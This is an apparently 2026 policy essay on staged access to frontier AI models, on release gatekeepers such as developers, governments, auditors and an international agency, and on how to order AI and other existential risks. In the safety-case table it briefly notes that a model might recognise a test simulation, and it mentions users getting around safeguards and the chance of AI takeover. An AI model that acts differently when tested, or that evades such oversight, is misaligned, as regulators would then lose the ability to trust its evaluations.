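Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, made an earlier version of the case with two academics in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They were responding to AI company leaders who had called for more attention to the risk of extinction. They argued that the greatest danger of a technology usually comes from people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power, and that the regulations these leaders proposed would strengthen the leaders' own position. The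 essay compares the leaders to people who want to profit from selling fire and also be trusted as the firefighters.

The essay also contains an argument for restricting access: a "rogue human" with AI could do the harm people fear from a rogue AI, and much sooner. If that is right, restricting the most dangerous abilities is reasonable, but the companies that profit from AI shouldn't write the rules alone.

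The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* likewise accepts that keeping out malicious users may be part of the answer. But it argues that current restrictions go too far, and that governments and companies should put the effort they spend on them into making infrastructure harder to attack. A government could, however, fund both restrictions and more secure infrastructure.

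### What wide access leaves unequal

Toh and Jain think people can get many of the benefits of openness from weaker models. Students can learn from small models that anyone may download. Researchers and businesses can register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations get the most capable. In 2023, according to Toh and Jain's summary, Seger and colleagues similarly recommended staged or gated access to the top models instead of unrestricted release, since such access can still serve many of the aims of open-source release.

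Toh and Jain would have independent bodies, not developers, assign models to tiers. That partly answers the objection about firefighters. But regulators would have to raise the tiers' limits regularly as defences improved. If the top tier started at a fixed level of ability, the public would stay near that level while approved users kept getting better models. At 14 or 15 points a year, the difference after three years would be larger than the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

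Opening a model to everyone doesn't make people equal either. Suppose ten companies all have the same model, but one owns half of the computing power and the other nine share the rest equally. The largest company can run nine times as many copies as any other. Wide access reduces its share of the AI work from 100% to 50%, which is much better than a monopoly but still very unequal. Barak also worries about this, and imagines one bad scenario in which computing power runs short and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which widens the gap.

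Poorer countries have the same problem with open weights. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), distinguishes an open licence from real access. A ministry may be free to download a model but lack the data, computing power and expertise to use it.

Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* applies this criticism to two open letters from July 2026. In one, more than 270 companies and organisations called for wider use of open-weight models. In the other, more than 1,300 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI. Truthout argues that both would leave the same companies in control of the most powerful systems and the infrastructure. That seems right about ownership, though who can use a model still matters, for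 example to a small newspaper investigating one of those companies.

Wide access may do even less for workers. Carvalho argues that the rich and powerful have always needed other people's labour, which gave workers a way to demand schools, pensions and the vote. If AI and robots can do the work, workers lose that leverage, and the owners have less reason to pay for a basic income. Unlike the threat to cut off a country, this could happen even if every employer had the same model, and wide access might bring it about sooner.

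The effect on incomes depends on who owns capital, such as companies, buildings and computers. Suppose the richest tenth of people receive 30% of all wages and 70% of all income from capital. If wages make up 55% of the economy, this group gets 48% of total income. If wages' share falls to 30%, the group gets 58%, even if no one has exclusive access to AI.

Many economists doubt that AI will make workers unnecessary. Carvalho cites Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who wrote in 2023 that AI didn't seem to be advancing fast enough to cause mass joblessness, though they expected it to lower many people's wages. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 41 points since March 2023, so their view of AI's pace may need updating. But a higher score doesn't show that employers can do without people. Carvalho presents the collapse of workers' power as an unlikely extreme that deserves attention.

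Barak thinks that a permanent underclass couldn't last in a democracy, because voters in economic pain would make the government act. Carvalho doubts that votes would still count for much once the people with money and weapons no longer needed workers or soldiers. Someone who agrees with Barak can treat inequality mainly as a matter for taxes and public spending, while someone who agrees with Carvalho will want to prevent it, since it may be impossible to reverse.

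### Who pays for delay?

Restriction can also be unfair to people who need the benefits soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later one. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years of life is smaller, since poor countries have younger populations, but he says it doesn't disappear.

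Bostrom's argument favours a still earlier launch if society gives extra weight to people who are worse off. One objection is that the young should have priority, because someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life. Giving them priority would make the best wait before launch considerably longer. Bostrom rejects this objection, partly because old people seem to value more time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

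The argument assumes that the worst-off people would actually receive the new treatments. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves such questions out of the paper. They can change the answer. Let a be a person's chance of receiving the treatment after a successful launch, and suppose that someone who doesn't receive it has the usual 40 years left. The average number of years after a successful launch is then

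V = 1,400a + 40(1 − a)

and the waiting rule becomes P = (m0 − 1/V)/(m0 + s). The table uses the same example as before, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Chance of receiving the treatment | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, future discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 9.6 years | 15.5 years |
| 10% | 11.5 years | 28.4 years |
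| 0% | Never launch | Never launch |

Even a 10% chance makes people fairly impatient if they don't discount the future, because the possible gain of 1,400 years is so large. Discounting gives people who expect to be left out good reason to wait much longer.

Unequal access can reverse the order Bostrom expects, in which poor people want to launch sooner than rich people. In one example, a rich person has 40 years left to live, a poor person has 30, and both discount the future at 3%. If both are sure to get the treatment, the poor person wants to launch after 9 years and the rich person after 11.3. If the poor person has only a 50% chance of getting it, they want to wait 12.8 years, longer than the rich person.

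The speed of distribution matters most for old people. Someone with a life expectancy of five more years has about a 2% chance of living to receive a treatment that takes 20 years to reach them. An earlier launch would help such people much more if governments had already arranged to make and pay for the treatments.

A restricted stage before release is a smaller delay, but it can still do harm. If it delayed a cure by six months, a person with five years left would have about a 10% chance of dying in that time. The developer could avoid much of this harm by giving medical researchers early access, since patients can benefit from a cure without using the model themselves. Opening the model to paying customers, as OpenAI and Google did with Astra and Argon, doesn't by itself bring the model or a cure to people who can't pay.

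### Ways to limit the head start

Staged access could include protections against each kind of unfair advantage. Audits would address the misuse of power, but they wouldn't give anyone outside the developer a share of its profits. Auditors need the same model that the developer's employees have, or they may miss what those employees can do with it. *Model access for third-parties* calls this "model access parity" and recommends it for outside safety researchers too.

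With dated widening, the developer announces in advance when each new group will get access and has to justify any delay publicly. This would help prevent a temporary restriction from becoming permanent. But the safeguards may not be ready by the announced date, so the date should trigger a review in which the developer has to show why the restriction is still needed, rather than an automatic release.

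A government could share the gains by taxing the profits from early access, or by requiring those with early access to supply the resulting medicines and software cheaply. Money is much easier to share out than a lead in research or political influence, so this approach works best when the stage is short and the advantage is mainly financial.

The table shows which assumptions favour each plan.

| Release plan | Wealth | Access | Oversight |
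|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once hosted release | People gain mainly by using the model, and most can afford it | Misuse is rare, or monitoring stops it | Outsiders with strong models are the best check on companies and governments |
| Open-weight release | Many people and organisations own enough computing power | Society can withstand the worst misuse, since nobody can revoke access | Companies and governments are more likely to abuse their control than criminals are to abuse the weights |
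| Long restricted stage | Taxes, public services or cheaper goods bring the gains to people without access | A few malicious users could cause a disaster | An independent body can monitor the approved users and the developer |
| Staged access with audits | Secret misuse of power is a bigger worry than unequal profits | Auditors can use the same models as insiders | Someone can act on what the auditors find |
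| Staged access with dated widening | Early users' lead would keep growing during a long stage | Safeguards will probably be ready by the date | Without a date, the people in charge would keep extending the stage |
| Staged access with shared gains | Most of the advantage is profit, which a government can tax | People need the benefits more than they need the model | The government can collect and distribute the money despite the companies' influence |

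## Who decides when a system may move to the next stage?

In 2026, OpenAI's managers cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Independent auditors or an international body could also make such decisions. The table compares what each would know and what it could do.

| Gatekeeper | Evidence it sees | What it can forbid | Whom it answers to | How it can fail |
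|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including training data and internal use | Any of its own releases | Its board and investors | It loses money by waiting |
| Government | What the law or the developer lets it see, plus secret intelligence | Whatever the law allows | Voters and courts | Political favour, too few experts, delay |
| Independent auditor | What its contract or the law lets it see | Usually nothing, but it can report to someone with more power | Whoever hires or accredits it | It goes easy on a client to keep the work |
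| International body | What member states agree to share | Little directly, though members could punish a state | Member states | Slow agreement, or a powerful state that refuses |

### Developers and the auditors they hire

The developer always decides first whether a system may move to the next stage, because nobody else can stop a model they don't know exists. But a developer can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

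On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, and have an internal team make sure the monitoring worked. It would also hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee both. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

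By December the companies had agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they would hire the auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. But none of the four layers requires the auditor's approval before a release, so a company could keep every promise and still launch a model after a bad report.

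The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A law that set one standard for everyone would reduce the need for competitors to negotiate their own.

An auditor may be too lenient if the developer chooses it. Suppose that each auditor wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models, and that auditors make their mistakes independently. If a developer has to satisfy two auditors, only 4% of dangerous models get through. If it can try three auditors and needs only one to pass the model, 49% get through. But requiring two passes also blocks more safe models. If each auditor wrongly fails 10% of them, 19% will fail at least one of the two audits.

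Illinois has legislated for safety audits, and in autumn 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient one.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants the federal government to accredit private organisations that would work inside AI companies. Zvi writes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that these organisations would call in federal or state enforcers when a company fell short. This would combine an auditor's knowledge of the company with a government's power to act. A regulator could also assign the auditors at random and pay them from a fee on developers, so that no auditor depended for work or pay on the company it audited.

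### The American government's voluntary review

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out the American government's role. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

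Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, but the order rules out any mandatory licence. It allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a May draft.

A 30-day review is a fairly small burden on a developer. The best models improve by 15 points a year on Epoch's index, or about 1.2 points in 30 days, while the gap between closed and open-weight models is 8 points. The narrow test is a bigger weakness, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be reviewed if it was bad at hacking. The order also doesn't set out what happens if officials find that a model is dangerous.

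Officials have other powers, though, including the export controls they used against Fable 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in practice created an involuntary licensing system, and cites the withdrawal of Fable and the restricted preview of GPT-5.6. This seems mostly right, because a company can't freely refuse a voluntary review if it suspects refusal could lead to an export order. But a proper licensing law would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal.

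The government has kept its criteria private. Agencies finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials met the leading AI companies that week. Developers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

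The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could lose access to the American models it tests, and the public would lose one of the few detailed outside sources of evidence about them.

Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and so avoid the review. But the government could publish the deadlines, the appeal process and the rules for choosing partners without revealing any questions.

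The choice of partners has been especially controversial. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that such powers could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. It adds that Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

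The government says it helps choose partners in order to protect critical infrastructure. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a developer might overlook in favour of its largest customers. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Without one, fifty partners could all find the same flaw.

Officials could pursue these aims without approving each customer. They could publish which kinds of organisation need early access and what security standards they must meet, and let the developer choose among those that qualify. Outsiders could then check whether the government had excluded a company for political reasons.

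### Laws with more force

European regulators have clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or make the developer withdraw it. A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

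Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission doesn't approve models before release. Developers must notify it of models that may pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of these models themselves. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal is much weaker for open-weight models, since a withdrawal wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

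Congress may eventually give American regulators similar powers. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

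The technology industry wants a single national standard because different rules in each state are expensive to follow. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a proposal to block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety.

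In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weighed heavily on more than half of voters in an exit poll. Members of both parties support compulsory safety frameworks for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the new Congress doesn't take over until January 2027, and the president's party won't control it, so it's hard to predict which bills will become law.

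### The comparison with drug approval

The FDA's system for approving drugs shows what a stricter gate might look like. Before a company tests a new drug on people, it sends the FDA its plan and earlier results, and the FDA has 30 days to object. Phase 1 trials usually give the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test it on up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials on 300 to 3,000, often for years. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1. About 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the drugs that pass Phase 2 also pass Phase 3, so 6% or 7% pass all three.

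Drug approval works partly because a company can't sell a drug without it, which gives the company a strong reason to pay for good evidence. The company must also state in advance what result would count as success, so it can't easily pick a flattering measure afterwards. Most large trials compare patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't. AI developers could copy all of this in a restricted stage.

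Even a large drug trial can't rule out rare harms. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after it approves them. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that it would suit frontier AI badly if regulators simply copied it from the FDA.

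One problem is defining the product. A pill's ingredients stay the same from month to month, but a developer can retrain a model, change its filters or connect it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, were one product or two. And if one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds it into a product, a regulator that licenses only the first may miss the change that made the model dangerous.

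Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about AI's harms, and to the way those harms might spread. Doctors know roughly which side effects of a drug to look for, but nobody can list all the ways AI might do harm. And while most drugs harm only the people who take them, a cyberattack carried out with an AI model can hurt people who have never used it.

AI also has no fixed use. A company seeks approval for a drug to treat a stated condition, and patients need a doctor's agreement to use it for anything else, whereas chatbot users decide for themselves what to use a chatbot for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that safety standards start from a system's intended use, and that most AI standards date from when systems had narrow purposes. Most organisations also don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Bacteria can evolve resistance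 to a drug, but people who want to misuse an AI system can also go online to learn how others got around its safeguards.

Drug approval is also slow. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, after trials that have taken years. At 15 points a year, AI would improve by 12.5 points during a ten-month review alone, which is more than the gap between closed and open-weight models. By the time the regulator approved a model, an equally capable open-weight model might be available for anyone to download.

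Approval is still possible despite these problems. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators can learn from other kinds of AI regulation first, and better tests would remove some of the obstacles. Restricting a stage to a fixed list of users avoids other obstacles, because a regulator can judge a model for those users without predicting everything the public might do with it.

### Release gates and safety cases

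In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes introducing approval gradually, in what he calls release-gate regulation. Developers would first have to share the results of their own safety tests. Later, independent bodies such as AISI would run the tests, with controlled access to the model and perhaps to its weights. Eventually, a regulator could decide whether to allow a high-risk model's release. If the evidence fell short, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

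Requiring approval only before release does not prevent harm during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Belfield would also have developers notify the government before their largest training runs. They would later have to submit a risk assessment and might eventually need permission, as people do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Governments could enforce this by allowing only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

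Regulators would choose which training runs to examine based on the computing used, starting at 10^26 operations. Belfield accepts that a model's abilities would be a more direct measure, but people often discover those only after training. The threshold spares small developers the paperwork, but it could miss a dangerous model trained with little computing on a stronger model's answers.

At either gate, a developer could present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to make one. The developer breaks its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. If a developer wanted to give 200 security firms access to a hosted model for three months, its safety case might include these claims.

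| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The users are who they say they are | Identity checks and contracts | Someone steals a firm's account |
| The model stays within its instructions | Simulations like AISI's | The model recognises the simulation |
| The developer would notice misuse | Testers try to misuse the model without getting caught | Criminals use a method the testers didn't try |
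| The developer can cut off access quickly | A practice shutdown | A user has already finished building an attack |

A regulator can examine each claim and look for any the developer left out. It only has to decide whether the model is safe for these firms to use for these three months, not for every purpose. The developer would need a new safety case before opening the model to the public, since the first claim would no longer hold.

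A case that depends on several claims can be weak even if each claim is probably true. If each of the four claims has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. The regulator should therefore ask what would happen if one were false. If the identity checks let in a criminal, for example, the developer's monitoring might still catch the misuse.

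A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had written a poor one, and neither QinetiQ, the independent adviser, nor the Ministry of Defence had corrected it. All three had assumed too readily that the aircraft was safe because it had a long service record.

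The Nimrod had three gatekeepers, but they shared the same mistaken assumption. The earlier calculation, in which two auditors let through only 4% of dangerous models, is far too optimistic for gatekeepers like these. If two auditors always make the same mistakes, they let through 20%, just as one would. A regulator could reduce this problem by paying a separate team to run its own tests and argue that the system is unsafe.

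### An international gatekeeper

National regulators can't control what developers do in other countries. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. It would help countries share the benefits of AI and check that they enforced common safety rules. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips.

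Inspectors would also have to find training runs that nobody had declared. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with a secret training run, so inspectors could look for these runs without seeing what the chips were working on. If a developer used 10% of its chips for such a run, and those chips always answered late, a check of 30 random chips would catch at least one about 96% of the time, since 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

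The agency would have much less influence over a country that could make its own advanced chips, and a powerful member might refuse an inspection that embarrassed it. Belfield also says the plan would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power or across many scattered sites. He expects such institutions to take years or even decades to build, but an open-weight model may match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by April 2027.

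## Which risks need to be dealt with first?

Whoever controls a gate has limited staff and money, so they must choose which risks to work on first. A risk might come first because it will arrive sooner, because its harm is irreversible, or because solving it would make other problems easier. Some problems can wait until people have better tools. These considerations often point to different risks. For example, people already misuse AI, which is a reason to start with misuse, but a loss of control could be much harder to reverse than a wave of fraud.

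### Risks of waiting and risks of change

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and it grows with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, such as a world with superintelligence, and usually doesn't depend on how long the move takes. A year of delay therefore always adds some state risk, but it doesn't necessarily make the step safer.

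*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk from superintelligence with other existential risks, using rough estimates, many of them from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. It puts the combined chance that natural disasters, nuclear war or environmental damage will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future at about 0.3% per century, or 0.003% a year. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by one percentage point. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

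Other new technologies bring much larger risks. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for one group of other human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for another. If these are independent, the total is about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, so delay still looks worthwhile if alignment research makes roughly the progress the paper assumes. But nobody has measured that progress, and if it lowered AI risk by only 0.05 points a year, delay would add more risk than it removed.

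*Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, says Bostrom considers today's state risks low compared with the step risk from AI. It also raises the "Great Filter" as a possible reason for doubt. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, so something may stop most of them from lasting or spreading through space. If this usually happens at about our stage of development, ordinary life may be more dangerous than Ord's figures suggest. This is weak evidence, though, because the main obstacle may be far in our past, such as the origin of life.

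EA Forum calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but some AI risks behave more like state risks. Once an open-weight model that can help make a pathogen is public, someone could misuse it in any year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the annual chance of extinction, h, rises as AI makes the economy grow:

h = m(1 − e^(−z(C − 1)))

C is consumption as a multiple of its starting level, m is the highest level the annual risk can reach, and z sets how quickly the risk approaches that level as consumption grows. If z is 1, the risk reaches 63% of its maximum when consumption doubles and 86% when it triples. A single check before release isn't enough for a risk like this, because most of the danger comes later. If extra wealth matters much less to people as they get richer, the planner in this model accepts very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes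 the economy grow.

### Should AI come before other dangerous technologies?

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that superintelligence should arrive before advanced nanotechnology, which people could use to make devastating weapons. A friendly superintelligence could help people handle nanotechnology safely, but if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence anyway. He concluded that it seemed safest to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

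An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose that AI and biotechnology each carry a 10% step risk of killing everyone, and that safe AI would cut the biotechnology risk to 1%. The chances of surviving both are

AI first: 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%

Biotechnology first: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

The two risks are the same size, so AI should come first only because it helps with the other one. But if biotechnology comes first, researchers may have more time to make AI safe. If the extra time halves the AI risk to 5%, the chance of surviving both rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, which is still lower than with AI first. With these numbers, waiting would have to cut the AI risk to 1% for the two orders to be equally good.

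Other changes can reverse the order more easily. In the table, waiting halves the AI risk in every row.

| Change to the example | AI first | Biotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| The AI risk starts at 30% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Safe AI cuts the biotechnology risk only to 8% | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| Better defences cut the biotechnology risk to 4% before either technology arrives | 89.1% | 91.2% |
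| If AI comes first, there is an extra 5% chance that people use early AI to cause a fatal pandemic | 84.6% | 85.5% |

It is better to deal with biotechnology first if the AI risk starts above about 17%, if safe AI would still leave a biotechnology risk of more than 5%, or if better defences would bring the biotechnology risk below about 6% in advance. So people who agree that aligned AI would help reduce biotechnology risk can still disagree about the order. Someone who shares the 2022 paper's guess of a 50% AI risk would want to delay advanced AI, unless the delay hardly reduced that risk.

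The example also treats biotechnology as a single step. Cheap gene synthesis might instead create a state risk that lasts for as long as people can make dangerous viruses. Suppose this risk is 0.5% a year and safe AI would end it. Building AI immediately gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting until the AI risk has halved gives 92.6% if that takes five years, but only 85.9% if it takes 20. Waiting is the safer choice if the AI risk halves within about 11 years.

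People may not have to choose between these orders. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that the main problem with rushing to AI is that it leaves less time for alignment research, and discusses Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In the example, if people could delay both AI and biotechnology until the AI risk had halved, then build AI first, they would have a 94% chance of surviving both. This is better than either order in the table's first row, but it requires countries and companies to hold back two technologies at once.

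*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) objects to considering superintelligence on its own. It distinguishes between whoever directs an attack and the weapon used. Superintelligence could direct an attack with a pathogen, but so could a capable human fanatic. If people already have a 30% chance of causing extinction with biotechnology, a superintelligence with a 10% chance of causing it adds only seven percentage points to the total risk, because it changes the outcome only in the 70% of cases where people haven't already caused extinction.

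Such a catastrophe would make AI less important, but it wouldn't make superintelligence any safer for the survivors. The possibility also shows a weakness in the AI-first plan, which works only if people survive until aligned AI exists. Vaccines, detection systems and protective equipment would help whichever technology came first, so work on them can start now, before anyone settles the order.

### Can everything else wait for aligned AI?

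Bostrom's argument is part of a broader case that alignment is urgent and almost everything else can wait. If people build a badly misaligned superintelligence, they may lose control and be unable to solve anything else, but an aligned one can help them with pandemics, poverty and bad government.

The philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reject this view in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, though they agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, someone searching for new drugs by hand today may not add much. They would also put off most preparation for nanotechnology, because they expect better AI to arrive first.

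Some problems will arise before there is AI that could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a human power grab could happen earlier than an AI takeover, because the AI would be helping people who already had some power. If the power grab succeeded, those people would also control the later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy.

Other problems come later but need early action. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. The last major space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, so new rules agreed in the next few years could still apply when AI makes it practical to use resources in space. New institutions take years to set up. Elected leaders usually serve for years, so voters who want responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have to choose them before they know it's coming.

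An agreement to share power may be possible only before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning, China has a 20% chance, and the winner gets all the power. Suppose each country also values power by the square root of its share, so the first 20% is worth more than the last 20%. The US would then value a guaranteed 80% share at about 0.89 and the race at 0.8, while China would value a guaranteed 20% share at about 0.45 and the race at 0.2. Both should therefore prefer a binding deal to the race, but after the race the winner has no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it's hard to make such promises credible.

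Starting too soon can also waste effort. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord warned that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats. A researcher might spend a decade on the wrong risk, or on a problem others would have solved anyway. He thought that doing specific research immediately instead of later might make it less than a tenth as valuable, while starting early on training and recruiting people might make that work ten times as valuable.

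Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was still 25 to 35 years away. One survey he used gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. 2040 is now about 13 years away, so the case for leaving specific research until later is weaker. He also noted that some work has to be done in order. If alignment research takes ten steps that each last a year, hiring ten times as many people in the final year won't finish it.

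### Preparing society first

Samuel Hammond, an economist, expects society to face a crisis before superintelligence arrives. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), he argues that companies could make billions of artificial workers with AI that is merely better than every human expert. Existing institutions could start to fail even earlier. If people then mishandled superintelligence, it would probably be because they had already failed to adapt to weaker AI.

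Hammond bases his expectation of rapid growth on the Solow model, a standard economic model in which doubling both labour and capital (such as machines and buildings) doubles output. In a common version, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. If AI increased labour tenfold and capital stayed the same, output would grow only about 4.6-fold, so Hammond expects capital to limit growth.

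That limit also makes his timetable hard to believe. He imagines 5,000 years of economic history happening in a couple of months, but companies can't build power stations and factories that quickly. His argument doesn't need such fast growth, though. If AI made lawsuits so easy to write that people filed twice as many, courts could develop huge backlogs even if the wider economy didn't change.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) similarly argues that the danger comes from AI quickly exposing the limits of human government and cooperation, rather than from AI acting against humanity. It cites work that extrapolates population and economic trends to predict a major transition in 2050, give or take 20 years. That range is too wide to show whether governments or alignment researchers need to finish first. The argument also seems incomplete, since better institutions alone wouldn't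 make a misaligned AI safe.

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three ways AI progress could unfold, each with different priorities. AI might have little effect on the world until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence, in which case alignment should come first and most other work can wait. It might transform the economy first, and governments would have to deal with unemployment and new concentrations of wealth before AGI arrives. Or it might first change how people find information and make decisions, which could help them cooperate or mislead them on a huge scale.

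The essay describes a sudden breakthrough in an otherwise unchanged world as less plausible than many AI safety researchers seem to think. AI had already become an important issue for voters by the American elections of November 2026, which supports that doubt. But a company could make a breakthrough internally before most workplaces change.

People may also be able to influence the order. Forethought suggests speeding up tools that help people coordinate or check claims, so that they are available before people have to make the hardest decisions. This is a good reason to work on some social problems early even if misalignment is the bigger danger.

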